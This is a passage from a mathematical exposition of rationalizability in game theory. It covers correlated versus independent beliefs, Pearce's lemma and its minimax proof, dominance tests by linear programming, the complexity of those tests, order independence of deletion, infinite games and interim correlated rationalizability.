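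They impose two conditions to ensure that the correlation comes only from this source. *Conditional independence* requires that player 3 would regard the choices of players 1 and 2 as independent if player 3 knew their hierarchies. *Sufficiency* requires that, if player 3 knew player 1's hierarchy, also learning player 2's would tell player 3 nothing more about player 1's choice. The conditions impose no restriction when there are only two players.

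In Brandenburger and Dekel's game, B meets both conditions. Suppose player 3 thinks there is a one-half chance that player 1 expects L and player 2 expects U, and a one-half chance that player 1 expects R and player 2 expects D. In both cases, players 1 and 2 also expect player 3 to choose B. Their best replies are (U, L) in the first case and (D, R) in the second, so player 3 expects a match and chooses B. The hierarchies of players 1 and 2 determine their choices, so no correlation remains once the hierarchies are fixed. This explanation doesn't need a sunspot, although one may still ask why player 3 would expect the others' expectations to be correlated.

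All of R is reachable in this game, but not in every game. Consider a variant in which players 1 and 2 may also stay out, and player 3 has a fourth strategy, E:

- Player 1 gets 1 from U or D in every case. Staying out gives 1 if the others choose L and E, and 2 otherwise.
- Player 2 gets 1 from L or R in every case. Staying out gives 1 if the others choose U and E, and 2 otherwise.
- Player 3 gets the same payoffs from A, B and C as before if nobody stays out. If anyone does, A and C give 1 and B gives 0. E gives 1 against (U, L) and one less than A in every other case.

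U and D are now best replies only if player 1 is certain of L and E. L and R require certainty of U and E, and E requires certainty of U and L. These beliefs involve only U, L and E, each of which is a best reply to one of them, so U, D, L, R and E are all in the set R. B is in the set too, because it is still the best reply to the belief that puts probability 1/2 on each of (U, L) and (D, R).

If everyone is rational and this is common belief, player 1 must have the same belief hierarchy when choosing U as when choosing D. In both cases, player 1 is certain of L and E, certain that player 2 is certain of U and E, and so on at every level. The hierarchies therefore cannot connect player 1's choice between U and D to player 2's choice, so player 3 must treat the two choices as independent. The earlier proof rules out B for such beliefs, and any chance that someone stays out makes B worse.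 The conditions therefore exclude B, although it is correlated rationalizable.

Brandenburger and Friedenberg left open how to describe their set exactly from a game's payoffs alone. Du gives a sufficient condition on payoffs. For any best reply set, Du first selects the strategies that only one belief about the set can justify. Du then removes any strategy whose belief gives positive probability to a strategy outside this group, and repeats this until nothing changes. If no two remaining strategies of the same player are justified by the same belief, every strategy in the set meets Brandenburger and Friedenberg's conditions. In Brandenburger and Dekel's original game, every strategy has many supporting beliefs, so none is selected and the condition holds. In the variant, U and D remain and share a belief, so the condition fails.

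Du also studies a stricter requirement, under which a player's hierarchy of beliefs must determine the player's choice. This can exclude strategies even with two players. In one of Du's examples, a player's strategies a and b are both best replies only if the player assigns probability 1/2 to each of two of the opponent's strategies. Both a and b are rationalizable, but a player who chooses a must have the same hierarchy as one who chooses b, so neither strategy meets the requirement. Brandenburger and Friedenberg's conditions allow both, because the game has only two players.

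## Why does the set equal what survives iterated strict dominance?

By Pearce's lemma, a strategy in a finite game is not a best reply to any belief if and only if some mixed strategy strictly dominates it. Pearce proved this for two players. It also holds for more players if beliefs may be correlated, because we can then treat all of player i's opponents as one opponent who picks a joint strategy from S_-i.

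The easy half of the lemma is that a strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply. If a mixed strategy σ strictly dominates s, then σ has a higher expected payoff than s against every belief. That payoff is an average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in σ, so for each belief at least one of them also does better than s.

The other half is less obvious because, if s is never a best reply, each belief has a better alternative, but the alternative may change with the belief. Strict dominance requires one alternative that is better for every belief. *Rationalizability* (Dean, 2017) gives an example in which a player chooses top, middle or bottom, and the opponent chooses left or right. Top gives the player 2 against left and -1 against right, bottom gives -1 and 2, and middle always gives 0. If p is the probability of left, top gives 3p - 1 on average and bottom gives 2 - 3p. Top is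 better than middle when p is above 1/3, and bottom is better than middle when p is below 2/3, so middle is never a best reply. Neither top nor bottom dominates middle, but an even mix of the two does, since it gives 0.5 on average against both left and right.

### The proof

The lemma is that such a mixture always exists. Its proof uses John von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

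Fix a strategy s* of player i and imagine a zero-sum game between a deviator and an adversary. The deviator picks a mixed strategy σ over S_i, and the adversary picks a belief μ in Δ(S_-i). The adversary pays the deviator the gain from playing σ instead of s*:

g(σ, μ) = u_i(σ, μ) - u_i(s*, μ)

Here u_i(σ, μ) is the expected payoff of σ against μ. The minimax theorem says that it makes no difference which side commits first:

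max over σ of min over μ of g(σ, μ) = min over μ of max over σ of g(σ, μ)

Call this common value v. It is never negative, because the deviator can always pick s* itself and gain 0.

On the left, the deviator commits first. If v is positive, some σ gains a positive amount whatever the adversary does, so σ strictly dominates s*. If v is 0, no σ strictly dominates s*.

On the right, the adversary commits first. If v is 0, there is a belief μ under which the deviator cannot gain, so s* is a best reply to μ. If v is positive, no such belief exists. Therefore s* is either strictly dominated or a best reply to some belief, but not both.

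*Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) uses the same proof for a version with a margin Δ. If s* earns at least Δ less than the best reply against every belief, then a single mixed strategy earns at least Δ more than s* whatever the opponents play. In Dean's example, the largest such Δ is 0.5.

### Why the opponents must choose jointly

The adversary in this proof can pick any distribution over the opponents' joint strategies. If the adversary could pick only independent beliefs, the deviator's guarantee would not change, because the worst case for any σ is a single joint strategy, and certainty of one joint strategy is an independent belief. But the adversary would have fewer ways to limit the deviator's gain, so the right-hand side could be larger than the left.

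In Brandenburger and Dekel's three-player game, player 3 can gain at least 0.15 against any independent belief by switching from strategy B to A or C, depending on the belief, but no single mixture of strategies does better than B against all of these beliefs.

Hillas and Kohlberg trace the failure to the set of independent beliefs not being convex. The minimax theorem needs a set of beliefs that contains every average of its members, but an average of independent beliefs can be correlated. The theorem still doesn't apply if each opponent's probabilities are averaged separately, which always produces another independent belief, because the expected payoff multiplies the opponents' probabilities together and so is not linear under this kind of averaging.

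With more than two players, a strategy can be undominated without being a best reply to any independent belief. Bernheim's and Pearce's original concept allows only independent beliefs, so it can give a smaller set than iterated strict dominance.

### From one round to the whole procedure

Iterated strict dominance deletes strictly dominated strategies, then deletes those that are strictly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and continues until there are none. Suppose that iterated dominance and ρ have both reached the product set X. The lemma also applies to the smaller game in which each player i has only the strategies in X_i, so a strategy in X_i survives the next round of dominance exactly when it is at least as good as everything else in X_i against some belief about X_-i.

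The operator ρ is stricter, since it compares the strategy with every strategy in S_i. But we saw that in a finite game the two comparisons keep the same strategies when we start from the whole game, so the two procedures agree in every round and both end at R.

The lemma applies to mixed strategies too. In the game of sixteen outcomes, a1 and a3 are both rationalizable, but a coin toss between them is never a best reply, so by the lemma some strategy must strictly dominate it. One such strategy plays a2 with probability 0.9 and a4 with probability 0.1. It gives 4.5, 2.7, 4.5 and 1 against the four columns, more than the coin toss gives against each. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) relies on this connection between best replies and dominance. If every strategy in a group is a best reply to the same belief, then so is every mixture of them, and nothing can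 strictly dominate any of those mixtures. This doesn't apply to a1 and a3, because no single belief makes both of them best replies.

The procedure still needs to delete only pure strategies. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, point out that deleting an opponent's mixed strategy never makes a new dominance possible. If s does better than t against a mixed strategy, s also does better than t against at least one of the pure strategies in that mixture, and that pure strategy is still in the game.

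### Testing a strategy with a linear programme

A linear programme maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and computers solve such problems quickly. The value v of the deviator's game is the solution to one. To test s* when the remaining set is X, choose a probability σ(t) for each strategy t in X_i, and a number ε, so as to

maximise ε

subject to Σ_t σ(t) · u_i(t, s_-i) ≥ u_i(s*, s_-i) + ε for every s_-i in X_-i,

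with Σ_t σ(t) = 1 and every σ(t) ≥ 0.

The number ε is the gain that σ guarantees. If the maximum is positive, σ strictly dominates s*. If it is 0, s* survives.

For b4 in the game of sixteen outcomes, let p1 to p4 be the probabilities of b1 to b4. There is one constraint for each of A's rows:

| A's row | Constraint |
|---|---|
| **a1** | 7p1 + 5p2 + p4 ≥ 1 + ε |
| **a2** | 2p1 + 3p2 + 2p3 + p4 ≥ 1 + ε |
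| **a3** | 5p2 + 7p3 + p4 ≥ 1 + ε |
| **a4** | -2p2 - p4 ≥ -1 + ε |

The left side of the last constraint is never above 0, so ε cannot exceed 1. Setting p1 = p3 = 1/2 achieves ε = 1, with gains over b4 of 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 1 in the four rows. Any mix of b1 and b3 that gives b1 a probability between 1/7 and 6/7 also strictly dominates b4, though the guaranteed gain is below 1 near the ends of that range. As we saw earlier, no single column strictly dominates b4, so a test for dominance by pure strategies alone would keep b4, and then a4 as well.

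Conitzer and Sandholm use a slightly different programme, which adds a constant to make all payoffs positive and then finds the smallest total weight on the player's strategies that gives at least the payoff of s* against everything the opponents can play. If that total is below 1, s* is strictly dominated, because putting the unused weight on any strategy raises the payoff everywhere. For example, if we add 3 to each of B's payoffs, weights of 0.4 on b1 and 0.4 on b3 give at least b4's payoff in every row, leaving 0.2 unused.

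One can also search for the belief directly. In *Algorithms for Closed Under Rational Behavior (CURB) Sets*, Benisch, Davis and Sandholm (2014) give a two-player programme that looks for probabilities over the opponent's strategies that make s* at least as good as every alternative. By Pearce's lemma, exactly one of the two searches succeeds, and the dominating mixture or supporting belief it finds proves whether s* is strictly dominated. For a4, the belief search succeeds in the first round, for example with certainty that the opponent plays b4, but fails once b4 is eliminated.

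Computing R takes at most n² of these tests, where n is the total number of strategies, because each round tests every remaining strategy once and there are at most n rounds. The game of sixteen outcomes takes 21 tests, with eight in the first round, seven in the second and six in the third. Each test is a linear programme no larger than the payoff table. An algorithm can solve each programme in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, so it can also compute R in polynomial time.

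The input here is the payoff table, which grows very fast with the number of players. With twenty players and two strategies each, the table has about a million joint outcomes and lists twenty payoffs for each.

Checking whether a pure strategy dominates s* doesn't require a linear programme. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes comparing s* with every other pure strategy, which takes time proportional to the size of the table. This is a quick first check, but it misses strategies like b4, which only a mixed strategy dominates.

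A Nash equilibrium is much harder to compute. Finding one is PPAD-complete even with two players, so there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for it. *Who Observes Whom* (FayazBakhsh and Fazli, 2026) studies a model in which some players can observe the strategies of others. If nobody observes anybody, the model predicts the correlated rationalizable strategies, and finding a predicted outcome takes polynomial time. If just one player observes another, without being observed in return, finding a predicted outcome becomes PPAD-hard. The observed player knows that the observer will play a best reply to the strategy she uses, so she can justify only her Nash equilibrium strategies.

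### Independent beliefs are harder to test

With independent beliefs and more than two players, we can no longer replace the search for a belief with a test for dominance. We have to find a separate set of probabilities for each opponent, and the expected payoffs multiply these probabilities together. Benisch and colleagues note that the constraints are already quadratic with three players, and they leave finding a polynomial-time algorithm to later work.

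There is good reason to think that no such algorithm exists. *The Real Computational Complexity of Minmax Value and Equilibrium Refinements in Multi-player Games* (Hansen, 2017) studies player 1's minmax value, the lowest payoff to which players 2 and 3 can hold player 1 if they randomise independently and player 1 replies as well as possible. Hansen proves that comparing this value with a given number is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem, the existential theory of the reals, is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of equally hard problems, lists the question as "is player 1's minmax value at most 0?".

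A small change to the game turns this into a question about rationalizability. Give player 1 an extra strategy, staying out, that always gives a payoff of 0. Then make players 2 and 3 indifferent between all outcomes, so that each of their strategies is always a best reply and is never eliminated. Staying out is now independently rationalizable exactly when some pair of independent mixtures by players 2 and 3 holds the expected payoff of each of player 1's other strategies to 0 or less, which means that player 1's minmax value in the original game is at most 0. Testing independent rationalizability with three players is therefore at least as hard as Hansen's problem. Miltersen (2008), in *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, adds a strategy to a three-player game in a similar way to show that a refinement of Nash equilibrium is hard to check.

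If players 2 and 3 could correlate their choices, the same question would need only one linear programme.

### Does the order of deletion matter?

So far each round has deleted every strictly dominated strategy at once. In a finite game, we can instead delete them one at a time or in any groups, and we still end at R.

The first half of the proof is the same as for deleting strategies that are never best replies. Every strategy in R is a best reply to some belief about R, so no mixture can strictly dominate it while the rest of R remains, and no order of deletion removes it.

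We also need to show that nothing outside R survives. Let X now be the final set, and take any strategy s in X_i. Nothing in X strictly dominates s, so by the lemma s is at least as good as everything else in X_i against some belief μ about X_-i. Let t be a best reply to μ in S_i. The opponents' strategies in X were present at every earlier stage, so μ was always an allowed belief and nothing ever strictly dominated t. Therefore t is still in X_i, and s does at least as well as t against μ, so s is a best reply to μ in the original game. X is therefore a best reply set and lies inside R.

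In a finite game, the order in which strictly dominated strategies are deleted does not affect the result, and nothing in the proof depends on the number of players. In footnote 10 of his 1984 paper, Bernheim compares his procedure with this one and mistakenly says that order matters when there are more than two players. The mistake does not affect his own procedure, which deletes strategies for all players simultaneously. Apt, in *Order Independence and Rationalizability*, credits the correct result to Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990) and to Stegeman (1990). He shows that order also makes no difference in finite games when the deleted strategies are those that are never best replies, whether beliefs are correlated, independent or assign probability one to a single joint strategy. Order can matter in some infinite games, including some with only two players.

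Conitzer and Sandholm found that the order of deletion can matter in finite games if we limit how many pure strategies a dominating mixture may use. Suppose that a mixture dominates s, and we then delete one of the strategies in the mixture. We can normally replace the deleted strategy with whatever dominated it, and the new mixture still dominates s. But the new mixture may use more strategies than the limit allows. With a limit of three, deciding whether some order of deletion eliminates a given strategy is NP-complete.

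### Weak dominance

One strategy *weakly dominates* another if it is at least as good against every joint strategy of the opponents and better against at least one. The order of deletion does matter for weakly dominated strategies, even with two players. In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, the column player always gets 1 from L and 0 from M or R. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

| Row player's payoff | L | M | R |
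|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **D** | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we delete M first, U weakly dominates D, because they give the same payoff against L and U gives a higher payoff against R. Deleting D and then R leaves (U, L). If we delete R first, D weakly dominates U and we are left with (D, L). If we delete M and R together, U and D give the same payoff and both stay, which is also the result of iterated strict dominance.

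Strict dominance avoids this problem because deleting an opponent's strategy cannot undo it. If U is better than D against every strategy of the opponent, it is still better against those that remain. Weak dominance may depend on one strategy of the opponent, such as R in this game, and no longer hold once that strategy is deleted.

In a finite game, a strategy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some belief that gives every joint strategy of the opponents positive probability. As we saw earlier, this requirement makes the operator non-monotone, so the usual proof that the order of elimination doesn't matter does not apply.

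Conitzer and Sandholm test whether a strategy is weakly dominated in a given game with one linear programme, so that step is still easy. Iterated elimination is hard because there are many possible orders, and they prove that deciding whether some order eliminates a given strategy is NP-complete, even with two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1. *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies* also shows that iterated elimination is simple for strict dominance and hard for weak dominance.

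R can contain weakly dominated strategies. If the game above had no column M, U would weakly dominate D, but D would still be rationalizable because it is a best reply to the belief that the column player is certain to choose L. As Bernheim points out, Nash equilibria can also contain weakly dominated strategies, and (D, L) would be an equilibrium of this smaller game.

Machina's game, "guess the lowest positive integer", is the extreme case, since 1 weakly dominates every other number but all of them are rationalizable. The result changes if the players may name only the integers from 1 to 10, because 1 then strictly dominates 10. Against 1, naming 1 gives 0 and naming 10 gives -1. Against any other number, naming 1 gives 1 and naming 10 gives 0 or -1. Once 10 is eliminated, 1 strictly dominates 9 in the same way, and after nine rounds only 1 remains.

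Hillas and Kohlberg object to repeated weak dominance because it implicitly assumes that players consider a strategy deleted in a late round infinitely more likely than one deleted earlier. They think the only well-motivated strengthening of rationalizability of this kind is to delete all weakly dominated strategies once and only strictly dominated ones after that. Dekel and Fudenberg arrived at this procedure in 1990 by assuming that players are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In Machina's game, it leaves only 1 after a single round, whether or not there is a highest number. In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, it deletes M and R and keeps both U and D.

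## Do the definitions still agree in infinite games and under payoff uncertainty?

The proofs so far rely on the facts that every belief has a best reply and that a shrinking sequence of sets stops changing after finitely many rounds. Both hold in finite games, but either can fail when players have infinitely many strategies, as when a firm can set any price in a range.

The definitions still agree if every strategy set is compact and every payoff function is continuous. A set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. For example, an interval that includes both endpoints is compact. A payoff function is continuous if small changes in strategies cause only small changes in payoff.

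Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 1, and player i's payoff is -(s_i - s_j/2)², so the best reply to a belief is half the number the player expects from the opponent. Then ρ(S) contains the numbers up to 1/2, ρ²(S) those up to 1/4, and so on. The sets shrink in every round, and 0 is the only number in all of them. {0} × {0} is a fixed point. Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities, can narrow in the same way.

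Bernheim proves that in compact games with continuous payoffs, the strategies that survive every finite round of elimination form the largest fixed point, and that this set is nonempty. He assumes independent beliefs, but the result also holds for correlated beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz prove a more general version in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Infinite Games*. Their argument, applied to the present setting, is as follows.

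Let X be the set of strategies that belong to every ρ^k(S), and take any s in X_i. For each k, s is a best reply to some belief μ_k about strategies in ρ^k(S). By compactness, some subsequence of these beliefs converges to a belief μ. Each ρ^k(S) is closed, so μ gives probability 1 to each of these sets, and therefore to X. If some strategy did better than s against μ, then by continuity it would also do better against μ_k for some large k, which is impossible. So s is a best reply to μ, and X is a best reply set. X also contains R, as in finite games, so X = R. X is not empty because a shrinking sequence of nonempty compact sets has a common member.

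Without compactness, R can be empty even if every belief has a best reply. This happens when we remove 0 from the halving game, because no positive number is below all of the bounds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and so on.

### Pearce's lemma in compact games

Zimper (2005) shows in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* that Pearce's lemma also extends to compact games with continuous payoffs. Zoble (2025) gives a short proof in *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, based on the same zero-sum game between a deviator and an adversary. Compactness and continuity ensure that this game has a Nash equilibrium. If s* is never a best reply, the deviator's mixed strategy in that equilibrium strictly dominates s*.

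In some games, it is enough to check for dominance by pure strategies. A payoff function is *quasiconcave* in a player's own strategy if a strategy between two others is never worse than both of them. *Pure strategy dominance with quasiconcave utility functions* proves that if payoffs are also continuous and strategy sets are compact and convex, a strategy is never a best reply exactly when another pure strategy strictly dominates it. In the halving game, 0.5 strictly dominates 0.6, because half the opponent's number is never above 0.5.

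### When a player has no best reply

The operator ρ compares a strategy with all the player's strategies in the original game, which Apt calls a global comparison. The restricted operator ρ̄ is local because it compares the strategy only with the player's remaining strategies. Starting from the whole game, both operators lead to R in finite games, but Apt uses a model of price competition to show that they can lead to different results in infinite games.

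Two firms with no costs each set a price above 0 and up to 100. Customers buy 100 - p units when the lowest price is p. The cheaper firm makes all the sales, and the firms split them if they tie. Apt assumes each firm is certain its rival will set one particular price.

If a firm is certain that its rival's price is above 50, its best reply is 50, which earns 50 × 50 = 2,500. If it is certain that the rival's price is 50 or less, it has no best reply, because any price below the rival's earns less than a slightly higher one that still undercuts the rival. So only 50 survives the first round for each firm.

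The local operator stops there, because each firm has one price left and nothing to compare it with. But when both firms charge 50, each earns 1,250, and a firm that switched to 49 would earn 2,499. The global operator therefore removes 50 as well and leaves no prices. This is consistent with the game having no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

The empty result depends on each firm being certain of its rival's price. Suppose instead that a firm thinks its rival's price exceeds p with probability 1,600/(p(100 - p)) for every p from 20 up to 40, and never exceeds 40. This leaves a two-thirds chance that the rival charges exactly 40. Every price from 20 to just below 40 then earns an expected profit of 1,600, and every other price earns less, so 20 is a best reply. A similar belief about rival prices below 50 justifies any price below 50. With probabilistic beliefs, R therefore contains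 every price below 50. The example is evidence against the local operator and does not show that price competition leaves firms without a rational choice.

### Why the order of deletion matters for the local operator

Because ρ is monotone, the order in which we delete strategies does not affect which ones remain at the end. The argument is the same for infinite games as for finite ones. Apt's general proof covers any kind of belief for which a larger set of opponents' strategies permits every belief that a smaller one does. It also applies to some players who do not maximise expected payoff, such as a cautious player who judges each strategy by its worst average payoff over several probability distributions. The distributions available for a smaller set remain available for a larger one.

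The local operator has no such guarantee. In the price game with certain beliefs, if we first delete only the prices above 50, none of the remaining prices is a best reply to any of them, so the next round deletes everything. A full deletion in the first round would leave the price 50. Apt finds it counterintuitive that a partial deletion should end up eliminating more than a full one.

The problem also arises with probabilistic beliefs. Suppose each of two players names a natural number and receives that number as a payoff. No number is a best reply to any belief, so R is empty. But if we delete every number except 7 in the first round, the local operator keeps 7, since no larger number remains to compare it with. We could keep any other number in the same way, so the result depends only on which numbers we choose to delete.

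### Continuing past infinitely many rounds

Even the global operator may not reach a fixed point after all the finite rounds. In Apt's example, each of two players chooses either a number from 0, 1, 2, ... or an additional strategy, x.

- If player 2 names a number m, player 1 gets m + 1 from naming m + 1 or from x, and 0 from anything else.
- If player 1 names a number m, player 2 gets m from naming m or from x, and 0 from anything else.
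- If the opponent chooses x, a player who names a number gets that number as a payoff. Choosing x as well gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 a payoff of -1.

There is no best reply to x, because a larger number always gives a higher payoff. The number 0 is never a best reply for player 1, so round 1 deletes it. Player 2 could justify 0 only by expecting player 1 to name 0, so round 2 deletes player 2's 0. Player 1 could justify 1 only by expecting player 2 to name 0, so round 3 deletes player 1's 1, and so on. Each number is deleted after finitely many rounds, but x survives every round because it is a best reply to any large enough number.

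After all the finite rounds, only x is left for each player. But x is not a best reply to x, so one more application of ρ gives the empty set. Apt again assumes that players are certain of one opposing strategy, but allowing for uncertainty would not change the result. If a player is unsure which number the opponent will name, x earns the average of the payoffs from guessing correctly, which is more than any single number earns on average. If the opponent might choose x, larger and larger numbers do better.

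*Transfinite iteration* makes this extra round precise. Stage ω consists of the strategies that are in every set of the sequence S, ρ(S), ρ²(S) and so on. We then apply ρ to it to get stage ω + 1, and continue. After each further infinite run of stages, we again keep only the strategies that are in all of them. Since the sets only shrink, the process eventually stops, and by Tarski's theorem the result is the largest fixed point. Apt's game needs ω + 1 stages.

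The local operator would stop at x. Here it always keeps x for both players, so no order of deletion makes it reach the empty set.

In 1994, Barton Lipman constructed a two-player game in which ω stages of elimination are not enough, even though players may hold probabilistic beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz note that his game has countably many strategies. They also report a 2010 result by Itai Arieli for games with continuous payoffs whose strategy sets need not be compact. In these games, the process may have to continue to the first uncountable stage, which comes after every stage one could reach by counting through a list, but it never has to go further.

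Apt defends attributing such reasoning to players by noting that mathematicians use both finite and infinite forms of reasoning, and sees no reason to restrict the study of games to finite methods. A more modest defense is that the players need not carry out the process at all, because a short argument shows that only the empty set is a best reply set in the game with x. A best reply set that contained player 1's 5 would have to contain player 2's 4, then player 1's 4, and so on down to player 1's 0, which no belief justifies. The same argument rules out every other number, and x is justified only when the opponent names a number, so the set must be empty.

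Weinstein and Yildiz hold that when the definitions differ, the fixed point is the right one because it corresponds to common knowledge of rationality. Apt accepts that the fixed point can be empty, and takes this to mean that the players have no rational strategy.

### What a best reply to every belief restores

Apt shows that the local and global operators agree if every belief in the original game has a best reply. The proof for finite games then carries over, so the two operators produce the same set at every stage, finite or transfinite, and the order of deletion does not affect the result of either.

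The condition holds in compact games with continuous payoffs. If players are always certain of their opponents' strategies, it is enough for each player's payoff to be *upper semicontinuous* in their own strategy, meaning the payoff may jump up at a particular strategy but may not drop there. The price game violates this requirement because a firm's profit falls by half when it matches its rival's price instead of undercutting it.

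The condition does not guarantee that ω stages are enough. Apt modifies the game with x by removing x and adding a third player, who also names a number but always gets 0. Each belief now has a best reply, and the finite rounds again delete every number for players 1 and 2. Player 3 keeps every number through these rounds because they all give the same payoff. At stage ω, players 1 and 2 have no strategies left for player 3 to hold beliefs about, so stage ω + 1 deletes player 3's numbers too.

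### Strict dominance in infinite games

Iterated strict dominance has the same difficulty when each comparison uses only the remaining strategies. In another example from Apt, two players each choose an amount above 0 and up to 100 and get a payoff equal to that amount, except that both get 0 if both choose 100. Any amount below 100 is strictly dominated by a slightly larger one that is also below 100. Nothing dominates 100, because it gives the highest payoff against every smaller amount. The usual procedure therefore leaves only 100 for each player, so both get 0. If we could still compare 100 with the deleted amounts, any of them would dominate it, because each gives a positive payoff against 100.

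Martin Dufwenberg and Mark Stegeman showed in 2002 that the result of the usual procedure can depend on the order of deletion in infinite games. As Apt reports, they also found conditions under which it does not. If a game is compact and its payoffs are continuous, every order that stops within ω stages ends at the same nonempty set. The result is weaker if payoffs are only upper semicontinuous in each player's own strategy. In that case, if one order ends with at least one strategy left for every player, no other ending is possible.

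Yi-Chun Chen, Ngo Van Long and Xiao Luo changed the procedure instead of restricting the games. They let a strategy deleted in an earlier round dominate another, as Paul Milgrom and John Roberts did in 1990, and they continue through transfinite stages. In every game, their procedure gives the same result whatever the order of deletion, and it never deletes a Nash equilibrium. Apt traces the order independence to the monotonicity of the operator, just as for ρ.

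This repair does not make dominance equivalent to rationalizability. In an example due to Andrew Postlewaite, two players each name a number from 0, 1, 2, .... Naming 0 always gives a payoff of 1. Naming a positive number gives 2 if it is higher than the opponent's number and 0 otherwise. Nothing strictly dominates 0, because for any lottery over positive numbers, the opponent might name a number so high that the lottery would almost certainly lose. But 0 is never a best reply, because for any belief about the opponent, a high enough number wins with probability close to 1 and so has an expected payoff close to 2.

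For the same reason, a positive number is a best reply only if the player is certain it will win. Round 1 of ρ therefore deletes 0, round 2 deletes 1, and so on until no number is left. Strict dominance deletes nothing, since each positive number earns the maximum of 2 against 0. R is therefore empty, while iterated dominance keeps the whole game.

The easy half of Pearce's lemma, that a strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, can also fail if we loosen the definition of a belief. Suppose a player chooses between an option that gives 0 and one that gives 1/m, where m is the positive integer that the opponent names. The second option strictly dominates the first. Some theorists allow *finitely additive* beliefs, which can give probability zero to each single integer but probability one to all of them together. Under such a belief, the opponent's number exceeds any given bound with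 probability one, so the second option has an expected payoff of 0 and the first is a best reply. The usual definition of probability rules out such beliefs, so strictly dominated strategies are never rationalizable under it.

### Interim correlated rationalizability

In all these games, everyone knows the payoffs. When they don't, the usual model adds a set Θ of possible states, each of which fixes the payoffs, and gives each player a *type*. A type t_i specifies player i's private information, including a belief about the state and the other players' types. Each type chooses an *action*, and a strategy assigns an action to every type.

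Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, propose the analogue of R for this setting. "Interim" refers to the moment when players have learned their own types but have not yet acted. The procedure starts with every action for every type. In each round, an action survives for type t_i if it is a best reply to some *forecast*, a probability distribution over the others' types, the state and the others' actions. The forecast must meet two conditions:

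- It gives positive probability only to actions that have survived so far for the types that take them.
- Its probabilities for the others' types and the state are the ones that t_i already believes.

If there is only one state, no type has anything to be uncertain about except the others' choices, and the procedure gives R.

A player's forecast may correlate the others' actions with the state, even if the others' types tell them nothing about it. Correlation can therefore matter with only two players. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two states are equally likely and neither player has private information. Player 2 chooses L or R and is always indifferent between them. Player 1 chooses D, which gives 0.6, or U, which gives 1 if player 2 chooses L in the first state or R in the second, and 0 otherwise. If player 1 believes that player 2's action will always match the state, U is the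 best reply. If player 1 must believe that the action is independent of the state, U has an expected payoff of 0.5 and only D survives.

Dekel and colleagues compare their concept with an independent version, in which each opponent's action may depend only on that opponent's type. The independent version is sensitive to how the types are specified. In the same example, suppose each player now has two types, and a type of player 1 gives probability 1/3 to the first state with player 2's first type, 1/3 to the second state with player 2's second type, and 1/6 to each of the other two combinations. Every type still considers both states equally likely, and everyone is certain of this. But if player 2's first type chooses L and the second type chooses R, U wins with probability 2/3, which is more than 0.6, so U survives even with independence. The extra types add no information about the payoffs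 and only connect player 2's action to the state.

Such types make no difference when forecasts can be correlated. Dekel and colleagues prove that the surviving actions then depend only on a type's beliefs about the state, its beliefs about others' beliefs about the state, and so on. This is a strong reason to prefer the correlated version when we don't know exactly which private signals the players have seen.

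It has a drawback, however. Suppose two people may bet on which of two equally likely states holds, neither has any information about the state, and betting costs each bettor 1. If both bet, the loser also pays the winner 3. Each can rationally bet if each believes that the other will bet in exactly the state where the other loses. The bettor then expects 0.5 × 2 - 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, although together the two lose 2 whenever they both bet. Under the independent version neither would bet, because a bet has an expected payoff of -1 whatever the opponent's probability of betting.

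Dekel and colleagues defend the correlation by treating nature as another player. A player who doesn't know what will determine an opponent's choice can believe that the choice is correlated with the state. They also consider allowing correlation among opponents but not with nature, and object that adding a bystander can then change the result. If a third person with no stake in the bet knows the state, a bettor can believe that the opponent's choice is correlated with the bystander's, and so with the state, which makes betting rational again. The defence is persuasive when the model leaves out much of what the players might know. But in the betting game as described, the players know nothing about the state, so it seems hard to justify believing that the opponent's bets will track it.

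The iterative and fixed-point definitions of interim correlated rationalizability agree under conditions similar to those for R. Dekel and colleagues prove that they agree when there are finitely many actions and states, even if there are infinitely many types. Weinstein and Yildiz extend the result to compact sets of actions and to infinitely many possible payoff functions, provided that payoffs are continuous and that each type's belief changes continuously with the type. They also show that the set of rationalizable actions is then never empty.

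This extension covers many games with infinitely many periods, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A plan for that game specifies whether to cooperate after each of infinitely many possible histories, so there are uncountably many plans. If players discount future payoffs, the distant future has little effect on the total, which gives the continuity that the theorem needs. Weinstein and Yildiz also show that small errors in a theorist's account of the players' beliefs, at any finite number of levels, cannot make a substantially different action rationalizable, a property that no stricter concept has.

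*Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) extends the agreement to games with a continuum of players, each too small to affect the overall outcome. Economists use such games to study events like currency crises, in which many small investors decide whether to sell. The model specifies how characteristics are distributed across the population instead of listing individual players. Each player's payoff depends on their own characteristics and action, the state, and the joint distribution of everyone's characteristics and actions.

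Each round of the procedure first finds which distributions of behaviour are possible in each state, given the actions that remain for each type of player. It then keeps the actions that are best replies to some belief about the state and those distributions. If the sets of actions and states are compact and payoffs are continuous, the actions that survive every finite round form the largest theory of behaviour that contains exactly the actions that are rational for players who believe that everyone follows it.

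## What must players believe about one another?

R is meant to contain the strategies that rational players could choose if they believe one another to be rational, believe that the others believe this, and so on. So far we have supported this claim only with an informal chain of justifications. To prove it, we need to state exactly what players believe about one another's beliefs.

### Bernheim's systems of beliefs

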